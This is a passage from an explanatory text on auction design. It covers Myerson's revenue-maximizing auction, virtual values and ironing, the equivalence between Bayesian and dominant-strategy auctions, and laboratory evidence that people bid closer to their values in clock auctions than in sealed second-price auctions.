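The two versions impose different conditions on payments. In the half-price auction for two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a truthful bidder with value v wins with probability v and then pays v/2, which averages to v²/2. Myerson's formula gives the same average, v · v − v²/2. But if the rival bids 0.2, the dominant-strategy formula requires the other bidder to pay 0.2 whenever they win, while a bidder with value 0.8 pays 0.4 in this auction.

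In that auction, the seller could make truthful bidding dominant by switching to second-price payments. With some allocation rules, however, no change in payments can make truthful bidding dominant. *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two buyers each have a value of 1 with probability 5%, 10 with probability 15% and 100 with probability 80%. The table shows who gets the item.

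| | Buyer 1's value is 1 | Buyer 1's value is 10 | Buyer 1's value is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 2's value is 1 | Buyer 1 | Nobody | Buyer 1 |
| Buyer 2's value is 10 | Nobody | Buyer 1 | Buyer 1 |
| Buyer 2's value is 100 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 2 |

Buyer 1 wins 5% of the time when her value is 1, 15% when it is 10 and 20% when it is 100. Since these chances rise with her value, some payments make truthful bidding best on average. But when buyer 2 bids 1, buyer 1 wins if she bids 1 and loses if she bids 10. The rule is not monotone for that rival bid, so no payments can make it DSIC.

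On average, this auction earns the seller 85, and the winner gets about 96.23 in value from the item. Liu and colleagues checked all 19,683 ways of allocating the item without lotteries and found no DSIC auction among them that achieves both figures.

The example also shows that gaps between possible values can give a seller much freedom in setting payments. Liu and colleagues set buyer 1's average payments at 0.05, 1.05 and 6.05 for values of 1, 10 and 100, so the seller earns 5 from her on average. Payments of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.65 would also make truthful bidding best on average, but the seller would earn only about 0.55.

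Allowing lotteries removes much of the difference between Bayesian incentive compatibility and DSIC. Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent that every Bayesian incentive compatible single-item auction has a DSIC counterpart, possibly with lotteries, in which each bidder has the same average chance of winning at each value as in the original. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for many continuous distributions of values, a seller can get the best combinations of revenue and value without using lotteries or relying on the weaker Bayesian condition.

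Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy when no bidder's value depends on another bidder's information. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Myerson noticed that the distributions of values do not appear in his payment formula, so bidders have no reason to lie even if they think the seller has estimated those distributions wrongly. The seller uses the distributions to choose the winner, so a bad estimate can still cost him revenue.

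## The revenue-maximizing auction

Many allocation rules are monotone, so a seller who wants a DSIC auction still has to choose among them. Myerson asked which auction brings in the most money. In his model, the values are independent, and the seller knows the distribution each one is drawn from but not the values themselves. The seller can use any procedure, including several rounds, entry fees and lotteries. However, bidders will stay away if they expect to lose by taking part, and they will lie about their values if they expect to gain by it.

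With one bidder, the seller's best procedure is a posted price. If F(p) is the probability that her value is below p, a price of p earns p · (1 − F(p)) on average. If her value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is p(1 − p). Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2026) give the best price as 1/2, which earns 1/4. Half the time, the seller keeps an item he has no use for. But Myerson points out that if he sold it whatever she bid, she would never admit to more than a tiny value, and he would earn nothing.

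### Virtual values

With more bidders, the seller has to compare how much revenue he can get by selling to each of them. Myerson's measure of this is now called the virtual value. If f(v) is the probability density at v, the virtual value is

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The amount subtracted from v is the revenue the seller gives up to keep bidders with higher values truthful. Suppose the seller gives a bidder with value v a slightly better chance of winning. The bidder would pay v times the increase. But a bidder with a higher value could get the same chance by bidding v, so the seller has to charge less at every higher value to keep bids truthful. The probability of a higher value is 1 − F(v), so the lost revenue is large when higher values are likely and v itself is rare. At the highest possible value, no bidder can have a higher one, so nothing is subtracted and the virtual value equals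 the value.

A shop with a single price faces the same trade-off. To attract one more customer, it must cut the price for everyone, including people who would have paid more. Lecture slides from the University of Tokyo (2023) show that the shop's revenue from one more sale at price p is p − (1 − F(p))/f(p), which is the virtual value of a customer who would pay exactly p. Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, found that designing a revenue-maximizing auction is almost the same problem as setting a monopolist's prices for different groups of customers.

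The payment formula for DSIC auctions leads to an exact result about revenue. Hold the rival bids fixed, and suppose that a bidder with value 0 pays nothing. The utility of a truthful bidder with value v is then the area under x, her chance of winning, from 0 to v. Her average utility is

∫ (∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz) f(v) dv = ∫ x(z) · (1 − F(z)) dz,

because a chance of winning at z adds to her utility at every value above z, and those values have total probability 1 − F(z). Her average payment is the average value she gets from the item minus her average utility:

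∫ z · x(z) · f(z) dz − ∫ x(z) · (1 − F(z)) dz = ∫ φ(z) · x(z) · f(z) dz.

The right-hand side is her expected virtual value, counting zero when she loses. Summing over all bidders shows that expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value, counting zero when there is no sale. Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) reaches the same result by integrating the payments directly.

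The result also holds for Bayesian incentive compatible auctions, where x is the bidder's average chance of winning. So two auctions that always choose the same winner earn the same average revenue if a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing in either auction. Myerson called this the revenue-equivalence theorem. Vickrey's finding that first-price and ascending auctions have the same average price is a special case.

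To earn more, the seller has to change who wins. He should give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep it if no virtual value exceeds what the item is worth to him (zero if he has no use for it). The winner pays her threshold price.

### Two bidders with the same range

When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so φ(v) = 2v − 1. The higher bidder also has the higher virtual value, which is positive when her value is above 1/2. The revenue-maximizing auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, a set of lecture slides, asks students to prove that the reserve raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. The table shows where the gain comes from.

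| The two values | Probability | Average revenue without a reserve | Average revenue with a reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All cases | 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The seller loses a sale in the first case but gains more in the second, where the winner pays the reserve instead of a lower rival bid. The bidders' combined average gain falls by 1/6, from 1/3 to 1/6, while the seller's revenue rises by only 1/12. The other 1/12 is lost because the item sometimes stays unsold.

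Adding bidders does not change the reserve, because a bidder's virtual value depends only on her own value and its distribution. With ten bidders the reserve is still 1/2, though the chance of no sale falls from 1/4 to about one in a thousand. If the item is worth 0.4 to the seller, he should set the reserve at 0.7, where 2v − 1 = 0.4.

### Two bidders with different ranges

Suppose Ann's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Ben's between 0 and 2. Ann's virtual value is 2v − 1 and Ben's is 2v − 2. If Ann bids 0.8 and Ben bids 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so Ann wins with the lower bid. Her virtual value would have exceeded Ben's at any bid above 0.7, so she pays 0.7.

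Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy for both Ann and Ben because neither bidder's threshold price depends on their own bid. Ann's threshold is the larger of 1/2 and Ben's bid minus 1/2. Ben's is the larger of 1 and Ann's bid plus 1/2. Ben loses despite bidding more than Ann, but to win he would have to bid more than 1.30 and pay 1.30 for something he values at 1.20. Ann could bid 0.75 and still pay 0.7, but a bid below 0.7 would lose her the item and the gain of 0.1.

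Ben's handicap raises the seller's revenue because Ann alone is weak competition for him. In an ordinary second-price auction, Ben would never pay more than 1, even if his value were 1.9. Under the optimal rule, he pays at least 1 when he wins, and sometimes almost 1.5. Myerson explains that the discrimination discourages bidders like Ben from understating values near the top of their range.

The second-price auction without a reserve earns about 0.42 on average from these two bidders. The best single reserve for both, 0.75, raises this to 0.56, and the optimal auction earns 0.65. But one time in eight the optimal auction gives the item to Ann even though Ben values it more, and one time in four it leaves the item unsold.

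### Why the best auction is DSIC

Myerson required only Bayesian incentive compatibility, so a seller might have expected to give up some revenue by insisting on dominant strategies.

The seller gives up no revenue by using a DSIC auction. Expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value, and the optimal rule picks the highest virtual value for every list of bids, so no other rule can do better on average. If virtual values rise with values, a higher bid never turns a win into a loss, whatever the rivals bid. The rule is therefore monotone, and charging winners their threshold prices makes it DSIC.

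Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2024), in *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design*, proved a version for values from a finite list, such as whole cents. They allowed lotteries and required only Bayesian incentive compatibility, but found that a DSIC auction without lotteries still achieves the maximum revenue. Elkind's earlier work on finite lists had compared the optimal auction only with other DSIC auctions.

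### Irregular distributions

The argument needs an extra step if the virtual value sometimes falls as the value rises. Myerson calls a distribution regular if this never happens. The even distributions above are regular, but a distribution with many low values and a few scattered high ones may not be.

Suppose a bidder's value is between 0 and 1 with probability 3/4 and between 1 and 2 with probability 1/4, and is spread evenly within each range. Her virtual value is 2v − 4/3 below 1 and 2v − 2 above it. It rises toward 2/3 as her value approaches 1, drops to 0 at 1, and then rises again. A bidder with value 0.9 has a virtual value of 0.47, while one with value 1.1 has only 0.20. If the seller gave the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, a bidder could lose the item by raising her bid from 0.9 to 1.1, and no payment rule would make bidding her true value always best.

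Myerson's remedy, now known as ironing, replaces the virtual values around the drop with their average. In this example, every value between about 0.88 and 1.21 gets the same priority, 0.42. If two bidders are both in that range, the seller tosses a coin or follows an order fixed in advance. The new priorities never fall as bids rise, so the auction is again DSIC. If Ann bids 0.9, Ben bids 1.1 and Ann wins the toss, she gets the item and pays about 0.88. Always breaking such ties in favour of the higher bidder would also be monotone, but the seller would earn less on average.

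### DSIC counterparts of other Bayesian auctions

Manelli and Vincent (2010) proved in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* that every Bayesian incentive compatible single-item auction has a DSIC counterpart that gives each bidder, at each value, the same average chance of winning and the same average payment. The theorem also applies when the seller has aims other than revenue.

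Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, give an example with two bidders who are equally likely to have a low or a high value. Each wins with probability 1/2 if their values match and 1/4 if they differ. Averaged over the rival's value, each bidder's chance of winning is 3/8 at either value, and with suitable payments truthful bidding is best on average. But against a rival who bids low, raising one's bid from low to high cuts the chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/4. The seller can fix this by changing both probabilities to 3/8, which keeps the averages the same and makes the rule monotone.

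The general proof by Gershkov and colleagues also evens out probabilities. Among all the rules with the required averages, they choose one that minimizes the average sum of the squared chances of winning. If a higher bid ever lowered someone's chance, the seller could move some probability between cases and reduce the sum further without changing the averages, so the chosen rule must be monotone. Manelli and Vincent had assumed continuous distributions, and Gershkov and colleagues extended the result to finite lists of values.

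The counterpart may still choose a different winner in a particular case. Gershkov and colleagues describe a regulator selling an innovation to one of two competing firms. If it is worth much more to one firm than to the other, the regulator prefers to sell to neither, because the winner might drive its rival out of the market. Suppose the firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the regulator sells to the higher bidder only if the bids differ by at most 0.4. A firm with value 0.9 then wins only if its rival's value is between 0.5 and 0.9, so its overall chance of winning is 0.4.

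In the DSIC counterpart, each firm wins with a probability equal to its bid or 0.4, whichever is smaller, regardless of the other bid. The average chances of winning and average payments are the same as before. But the firm with value 0.9 now wins only 40% of the time against a rival with value 0.3, which the regulator wanted to prevent. The theorem helps sellers who care about averages, such as revenue or total value, more than those who need a particular result for a particular list of bids.

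The equivalence can fail when several different items are sold, when a bidder's value depends on what others know, or when values are correlated.

### Correlated values

Myerson's example of correlated values has two bidders who each value the item at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. A bidder's value is therefore informative about her rival's, and the seller can use this to make lying expensive.

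In his auction, a bidder with the highest value always gets the item at a price equal to that value. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a bet. She pays 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and receives 15 if the other bidder reports 10. A bidder whose value is 10 breaks even on the bet on average, because the other bidder's value is then also 10 with probability 2/3. A bidder with value 100 who reports 10 loses 15 on the bet on average, which cancels her expected gain from the chance to buy the item for 10. The seller earns 70 on average, which equals the average of the highest value.

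This auction is not DSIC. If a bidder with value 100 knew that her rival would report 10, she could also report 10 and gain 60 on average, instead of zero. Myerson notes that both bidders always reporting 10 is another equilibrium.

The seller can still earn 70 in this example if the only requirement is that truthful bidding be dominant. He could run a second-price auction, charge each bidder 60 when her rival bids 100, and pay her 30 when her rival bids 10. These extra payments do not depend on her own bid, so truthful bidding is still dominant. They also reduce her average gain to zero at either value. But a truthful bidder with value 10 can lose 60. If the seller guarantees that truthful bidders never lose money, his best DSIC auction sets a reserve of 100 and earns 66⅔. In other cases, requiring DSIC itself reduces revenue. Gershkov and colleagues cite an example by Crémer and McLean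 in which a Bayesian auction captures the full value of the item and no DSIC auction can.

### Selling without knowing the distribution

A seller who estimates the distributions wrongly can do worse than one who sets no reserve. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reserve of r earns 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³ on average, which is less than 1/3 whenever r is above 3/4. A seller who thought the values ran from 0 to 2 would set a reserve of 1 and earn nothing.

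The seller may do better to look for another bidder than to set a reserve. Bulow and Klemperer (1996) showed that when values are independent and come from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction with one extra bidder and no reserve earns at least as much on average as the optimal auction with the original bidders. In the example, a third bidder raises revenue from 1/3 to 1/2, while the best reserve raises it only to 5/12.

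Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a short proof by Kirkegaard. Among auctions that always sell the item, the second-price auction earns the most, because it gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value. Another auction that always sells the item runs the optimal auction for the original bidders and, if the item is unsold, gives it to the extra bidder for free. This earns the same as the optimal auction without the extra bidder, so the second-price auction with everyone included must earn at least that much.

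It follows that a second-price auction with n bidders earns at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue for the same bidders, whatever regular distribution their values share. With two bidders, the guarantee is half. Hartline reports that other auctions do slightly better, and the best known guarantee for two bidders is 0.525 of the optimum. No auction can guarantee more than 0.556, and the best possible auction is still unknown. If the seller can assume that f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises, which rules out distributions with long tails of high values, the second-price auction is the best choice and guarantees 0.715.

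In *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (October 2026), Bachrach, Chen and colleagues solved a related problem exactly. Their seller knows that bidders' values lie between 0 and 1 and are drawn independently from one distribution, which need not be regular. He does not know the distribution, only the average of the highest value, the average of the second-highest value, or both. He wants the largest average revenue he can guarantee under every distribution that fits this information.

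Some DSIC auction provably guarantees the seller at least as much revenue as any other procedure, even one that relies on equilibrium bidding, as long as every bidder has some way to avoid a loss. Which auction does this depends on what the seller knows.

| What the seller knows | Auction with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Average highest value | Second-price with a random reserve |
| Average second-highest value | Second-price without a reserve |
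| Both averages | Without a reserve if the second-highest average is high enough; otherwise with a random reserve |

Suppose there are two bidders, and the seller knows only that the higher value averages 0.5. Without a reserve, the seller is guaranteed revenue of only about 0.0858. In the worst case, each value is 1 with probability 0.29 and 0 otherwise, so the seller earns money only when both values are 1. A fixed reserve would help in that case, but it would fail if most values were just below it. Bachrach and colleagues therefore have the seller draw the reserve at random from a particular distribution, which here runs from about 0.11 to 1. This raises the guarantee to about 0.2095.

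To show that no auction can guarantee more, they found a distribution that fits the seller's information and limits every auction to that amount. Under this distribution, a bidder's value is at least p with probability 0.11/p, for every price p from 0.11 to 1. All these prices earn the same expected revenue from a single bidder. Her virtual value is zero unless her value is exactly 1, which happens with probability 0.11. Expected revenue therefore cannot exceed the probability that at least one of the two bidders has value 1, which is 0.2095.

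A seller who knows the average second-highest value needs no reserve, because a second-price auction without one earns exactly that average. Adding a reserve can only lower the seller's guaranteed average revenue. For example, if the average is 0.4, every bidder may value the item at exactly 0.4, and an auction with a reserve of 0.41 would then earn nothing.

Bachrach and colleagues also considered a seller who does not know how the values are correlated, and allowed any correlation. If he knows only that the highest value averages 0.5, the second-price auction without a reserve now guarantees no revenue, since only one bidder may want the item. A random reserve still guarantees about 0.187, and no other procedure guarantees more. Bets like those in Myerson's example do not help this seller, because he would have to know the correlation to set the stakes.

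## The ascending clock auction and how people bid in experiments

The revenue figures for DSIC auctions are based on the assumption that bidders bid their true values, but many people in laboratory experiments don't. People bid much closer to their true values when the seller uses a rising price instead of sealed bids, even though the two auctions give the same result if everyone bids truthfully.

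In an ascending clock auction, the price starts low and rises in small steps. At each price, every remaining bidder either stays in or leaves for good. When only one bidder remains, she gets the item and pays the current price. Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, writes that this is a far more common way to run a second-price auction than collecting sealed bids.

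Suppose three bidders value the item at 10, 8 and 5, and each stays in until the price reaches their value. One leaves at 5 and another at 8. The clock stops there, and the remaining bidder wins and pays 8, the second-highest value. The seller never finds out how much more the winner would have paid.

A plan to leave at a price b has the same effect as a sealed bid of b in a second-price auction. The bidder wins if all her rivals leave before the price reaches b, and she pays the price at which the last of them leaves. The second-price proof therefore also applies to exit prices.

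Bidders can often see their rivals leave, so they can follow plans that a sealed bid can't express, such as staying in only while at least two others do. Staying in until the price reaches one's value is still a dominant strategy. While a bidder is in, her rivals can't see when she plans to leave, so her plan can't affect what they do. After she leaves, nothing they do changes her payoff.

### Bids announced in turn

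A second-price auction can lose its dominant strategies if the seller reveals bids before everyone has bid. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, describe a version in which bidders announce their bids in turn, each hearing the earlier bids. In their example, the first bidder values the item at 10, and her rivals all plan to bid 9 if she bids 10 and 0 otherwise. If she bids truthfully, she wins at a price of 9 and gains 1, but if she bids 11, she pays nothing and gains 10.

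The allocation and payment rules are the same as in the sealed auction. But the DSIC inequality compares a bidder's possible bids while holding her rivals' bids fixed, and here changing her bid changes theirs. The rivals' plan need not lower their payoffs. A rival who values the item at 6 and hears a bid of 10 or 11 earns zero whether he answers with 0 or 9. Only the last bidder still has a dominant strategy, because nobody can react to her bid.

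Truthful bidding remains an ex-post equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else bids truthfully, no bidder would want to change her bid even after learning everyone's value. This is weaker than DSIC because it depends on rivals being truthful. The seller can make truthful bidding dominant again by keeping bids secret until everyone has bid, or by using a clock.

### Sealed bids and clocks in the laboratory

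In 1987 John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found that people in sealed second-price auctions tended to bid more than their values, while people in clock auctions were much more likely to follow the dominant strategy. They suggested that bidders don't notice the drawback of bidding slightly above their values, which is that the only extra auctions they win are ones where they pay more than the item is worth to them. They thought this was "far from obvious from the sealed bid procedure".

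Their experiment compared only two groups of people in each format. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, repeated the comparison with 144 participants at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of the sealed auction, and the other half played ten of the clock auction. Each person's value for a money prize was the sum of two random amounts, one between $10 and $110 that was the same for the whole group and one between $0 and $20 that was separate for each person. Each person knew their total but not its two parts. They kept any profits and saw all the bids after each round.

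Every group then played ten rounds of a less familiar version. In the sealed form, the highest bidder won only if she beat the second-highest bid by a random amount between $0 and $3, and she then paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. In the clock form, the price rose by a further random amount after the last rival left. Truthful bidding is still dominant in both, because the winner pays her threshold price. Li added these rounds to check whether people did better with the clock only because they had seen one before.

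The next table shows the average difference between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. This is how far the price, leaving out the random amount, was from what it would have been under truthful bidding.

| Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With a random amount, 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With a random amount, 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

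In the first five sealed rounds, the average error was about twice the $4 profit a winner could expect if everyone bid truthfully. Standard clock auctions were 31 percentage points more likely than sealed ones to end within $2 of the right price.

The same four people bid against each other in every round, so truthful bidding was dominant within each round but not necessarily over the whole session. A bidder could have bid high in one round to influence how her rivals bid in the next. Li assumes that people treated each round separately, and notes that earlier experimenters made the same assumption.

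Deciding step by step also helped in a task without bidding. Four people divided four money prizes, each worth at most $1.25, in order of priority. In one version, everyone submitted a ranking of the prizes, and a computer gave each person the remaining prize they had ranked highest. The correct ranking ran from the largest amount to the smallest, but 29% of the lists contained errors, and 36% of the games ended differently than they would have with correct rankings. When people took turns picking a prize instead, only 7% of the games ended differently than they would have with correct choices.

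### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li explains these results with obvious strategy-proofness, a condition stricter than DSIC. A procedure satisfies this condition if every participant has a strategy such that, at any point where she might depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Consider a bidder with value 10. If she leaves when the clock shows 7, she earns zero. If she stays and leaves at 10, she earns at least zero. Once the price reaches 10, leaving earns her zero and staying can't earn her more. The sealed auction fails the test, as the last row of the table shows.

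| Decision | Worst result of the dominant strategy | Best result of departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock at 7: stay or leave | 0 | 0 |
| Clock at 10: leave or stay | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed bid: 10 or 11 | 0 | 10 |

A bid of 11 could win at a price of zero and a bid of 10 could lose, but not against the same rival bids, because whenever 11 wins at a price of zero, 10 would too. To see this, the bidder has to work out the result of each bid she could make against each possible set of rival bids. Economists call this contingent reasoning, and people find it hard.

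Li makes the idea precise by imagining a bidder who knows which results could follow each of her bids but can't compare how different bids would do against the same rival bids. In a second-price auction, she knows that she will either lose or win at a price no higher than her bid. The same is true in a third-price auction, where truthful bidding is not dominant, so she can't tell that it is dominant in the second-price auction. Li proves that a strategy passes the worst-case test exactly when it is dominant in every procedure that this bidder could confuse with the real one.

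He also proves that every obviously strategy-proof way of selling a single item without lotteries is essentially a clock auction, though each bidder may have a separate clock. Li (2019), in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, corrects a special case of this theorem. A posted price that the buyer knows in advance is also obviously strategy-proof, since it is a clock auction with only one price.

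A seller can also use separate clocks to run the revenue-maximizing auction. Suppose Ann's value is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and Ben's between 0 and 2. Ann's clock starts at 0.5 and Ben's at 1, and they rise at the same rate. If Ann's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 1.2, Ben leaves when his clock shows 1.2. Ann's clock then shows 0.7, the price she would pay in the sealed version.

The revelation principle doesn't preserve this property. When a seller turns a clock auction into a sealed-bid auction, truthful bidding stays dominant but is no longer obviously dominant. Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, call obvious strategy-proofness a "gold standard" for strategic simplicity. It is less certain whether obvious strategy-proofness explains how people behave.

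### Which part of the clock helps

Unlike bidders in the sealed auction, clock bidders in Li's experiment watched the price rise, made their decisions as it rose, and saw how many rivals were left. Of these differences, only deciding as the price rises makes the auction obviously strategy-proof.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) separated the three by repeating Li's auctions in Berlin and adding three intermediate formats. They used the same random draws and had 66 to 72 participants in each format. In the "passive clock" format, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price. Each bidder dropped out automatically when the price reached their bid.

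| Format | When people see the clock | Do they decide as the price rises? | Do they see rivals leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | Never | No | No |
| Passive clock | After bidding | No | No |
| Passive clock showing exits | After bidding | No | Yes |
| Live clock hiding exits | While bidding | Yes | No |
| Ordinary clock | While bidding | Yes | Yes |

The first three formats are the same auction with different displays, so none of them is obviously strategy-proof. The two live clocks are.

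From the fourth round on, the passive clock removed about half the difference in errors between the sealed auction and the ordinary clock. Letting people decide as the price rose removed another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Letting them see rivals leave removed almost 40%. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that the results give "rather limited support for the theory of obviousness".

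The theory fit the first round better. Bids were about €12 to €15 away from values in the three sealed formats, but only €6 to €10 away with the live clocks. Most of these early errors were bids below value. People in the passive formats caught up within about a round, once they had seen a clock in action. The live clocks' early advantage might also have come from people already knowing how such auctions work. In the later rounds with a random amount added to the price, which nobody would have seen before, the live clocks had no advantage even at the start.

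The sealed auction was also the only format in which people learned to overbid. Eventually, about 40% of sealed bids were more than €1 above the bidder's value, compared with less than 20% in each of the other formats.

The effect of seeing rivals leave is harder to explain, because a bidder who knows her own value has no use for this information. The information made a significant difference only when people saw it while bidding. In the ordinary clock auction, people bid closer to their values if a rival in the previous auction had left at a price within €2 of the value they had in that auction. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

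Evidence from outside auctions is more favorable to obvious strategy-proofness. In 2024 Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov compared three ways of letting people choose objects in order of priority. When people submitted rankings, 72% followed the truthful strategy, and when they made tentative picks that the procedure could later reject, 75% did. When each pick was final, which makes the procedure obviously strategy-proof, 98% did. But people did not receive better objects with final picks than with tentative ones, so many of the mistakes they made with tentative picks may have been harmless.

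### Comparing neighbouring bids

Zhang offered another explanation in October 2026. People may find a dominant bid by repeatedly comparing one bid with the next, and a clock may help because it draws attention to these comparisons.

Suppose a bidder values an item at $3.50. Bids must be whole dollars from $0 to $7, and nobody gets the item if the highest bids tie. Her dominant bid is $4. To compare it with a bid of $7, she has to consider three cases. If the highest rival bid is below $4, both bids win at the same price. If it is $4, $5 or $6, a bid of $7 wins and loses her $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, while a bid of $4 earns zero. If it is $7, neither bid wins.

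Comparing neighbouring bids is easier, because they give different results in only one case.

| Bids | Highest rival bid that makes a difference | Lower bid earns | Higher bid earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $1 | $0 | 0 | $3.50 |
| $1 and $2 | $1 | 0 | $2.50 |
| $2 and $3 | $2 | 0 | $1.50 |
| $3 and $4 | $3 | 0 | $0.50 |
| $4 and $5 | $4 | 0 | −$0.50 |
| $5 and $6 | $5 | 0 | −$1.50 |
| $6 and $7 | $6 | 0 | −$2.50 |

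In each case, the lower bid ties and the higher one wins at the price shown in the second column. The bidder only has to ask whether she would want the item at that price. If she starts at $1, she moves up to $2, $3 and $4 and then stops. If she starts at $7, she moves down to $4. No step makes her worse off, whatever the rivals bid, so $4 is at least as good as any bid she could start from.

Zhang calls a procedure local improvement solvable if such steps always end at a dominant strategy. DSIC doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a seller posts a price of $10 and asks a buyer with value $12 to name a whole-dollar bid. If she starts at $5, bids of $4 and $6 do no better, so she has no reason to move even though $5 never wins. A reserve price creates the same problem for bids well below it. A buyer who knows the posted price would hardly be confused by the sale, which also passes Li's test, so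 comparing neighbouring bids can't be the only way people find a good strategy.

Li's test can also be a poor guide to difficulty. In a version of one of Zhang's examples, two players each pick a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus 20 times the other's. Raising her own number by 1 always earns a player 1 more, so picking 10 is clearly best. Yet picking 10 fails the test, because it could earn as little as 10 while picking 9 could earn as much as 209. A Sudoku puzzle with a prize for the correct solution passes, because no other answer can win anything, but it can still be hard to solve.

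In a clock auction, a bidder who decides at $3 whether to leave or wait for $4 is comparing neighbouring bids. The clock is also obviously strategy-proof, so Li's experiment can't show which of these two features helped bidders. The passive clock separates them at least partly, because it isn't obviously strategy-proof but people still watch the price pass through the possible bids one at a time. Zhang therefore attributes its benefit to the comparison of neighbouring bids.

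However, people also see what happens to their own bid on the passive clock, so they may be learning from the result. The clock helps only after a one-round delay, which fits both explanations. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch favour the learning explanation. They conclude that people don't look for dominant strategies and have to discover them through feedback, and that how the seller presents that feedback matters a great deal.

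An earlier experiment by Harstad (2000) also counts against the idea that step-by-step comparisons are enough. Bidders marked each price on a list as acceptable or unacceptable, and their highest acceptable price became their sealed bid. Many bid too little, and practice with the list prepared bidders less well for the ordinary sealed auction than practice with a clock did.

Telling people how the price works may not help either. In 2023 Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas explained to bidders that their rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid only decided whether they bought at it. With five bidders, this made no difference to how many bid truthfully. Zhang thinks the result fits his account, since the explanation doesn't lead people to compare one bid with the next, but he acknowledges that it could have other causes.

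His account doesn't explain why sealed bidders bid too much rather than too little, or why seeing rivals leave helps. He has proposed an experiment with two clock auctions for several identical items. Bidders would decide on each item separately in one auction and say how many items they want in the other. Neither auction would be obviously strategy-proof, so a difference in results would be evidence for the comparison of neighbouring bids. He had not run the experiment when he published the paper.

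### Dominance as a prediction

The DSIC inequality shows which bid is best, but many people in sealed auctions don't find that bid. Uncertainty about rivals or values can't fully explain this. In 2014 Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave people a card worth exactly $2 and asked them to name a selling price, to be compared with a random offer. This works like a second-price auction with one rival, and the best price to name was $2. On their first try, five out of six people named a different price.

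Weak incentives are part of the problem. A bidder who bids slightly above her value loses money only when the highest rival bid falls in the small gap between her value and her bid. Otherwise, she does as well as she would have by bidding truthfully, and she may take her profitable wins as a sign that she is bidding well.

If people bid truthfully because doing so is a dominant strategy, changing the cost of overbidding shouldn't affect their bids. Sotiris Georganas, Dan Levin and Peter McGee found in 2017 that such changes strongly affect bids in sealed second-price auctions. McGee and Levin found in 2019 that similar changes had little effect in clock auctions. This suggests that many sealed bidders respond to the profits and losses they expect, while clock bidders are more likely to follow the dominant strategy.

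The problem persists when the stakes are higher. Alex Rees-Jones found in 2018 that some medical graduates misreported their preferences in the system that assigns them to hospitals, although truthful reporting was their dominant strategy.

These experiments mostly test whether people can find the dominant strategy on their own. Li, for example, deliberately gave participants no advice on how to bid. He points out that bidders who don't understand the rules may have good reason to doubt a seller who tells them truthful bidding is best.

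DSIC is therefore a better guide to how people should bid than to how they will. It predicts behavior best for experienced bidders in a clock auction, though even there, prices in Li's experiment differed from the prediction by $1.77 on average in the last five standard rounds. It is least accurate for newcomers to sealed auctions. A seller who treats sealed bids as exact values will often overestimate demand, and the item may go to someone who overbid rather than to the person who values it most.

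For a seller who needs sealed bids, Zhang suggests that an online auction could collect the bids and then show the price rising until the last rival drops out. The display doesn't change the winner or the price for any given set of bids, so truthful bidding remains dominant. People who take part regularly may learn from it to bid closer to their values.

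## Oil tracts and other sales where bidders do not know their values

In the auction experiments, each bidder knew exactly what the prize was worth to her. A company bidding for the right to drill on an oil tract does not know what the tract is worth, because the oil is still underground. It may have a geological survey, but its rivals may have surveys too, and learning their results would change how much it was willing to pay.

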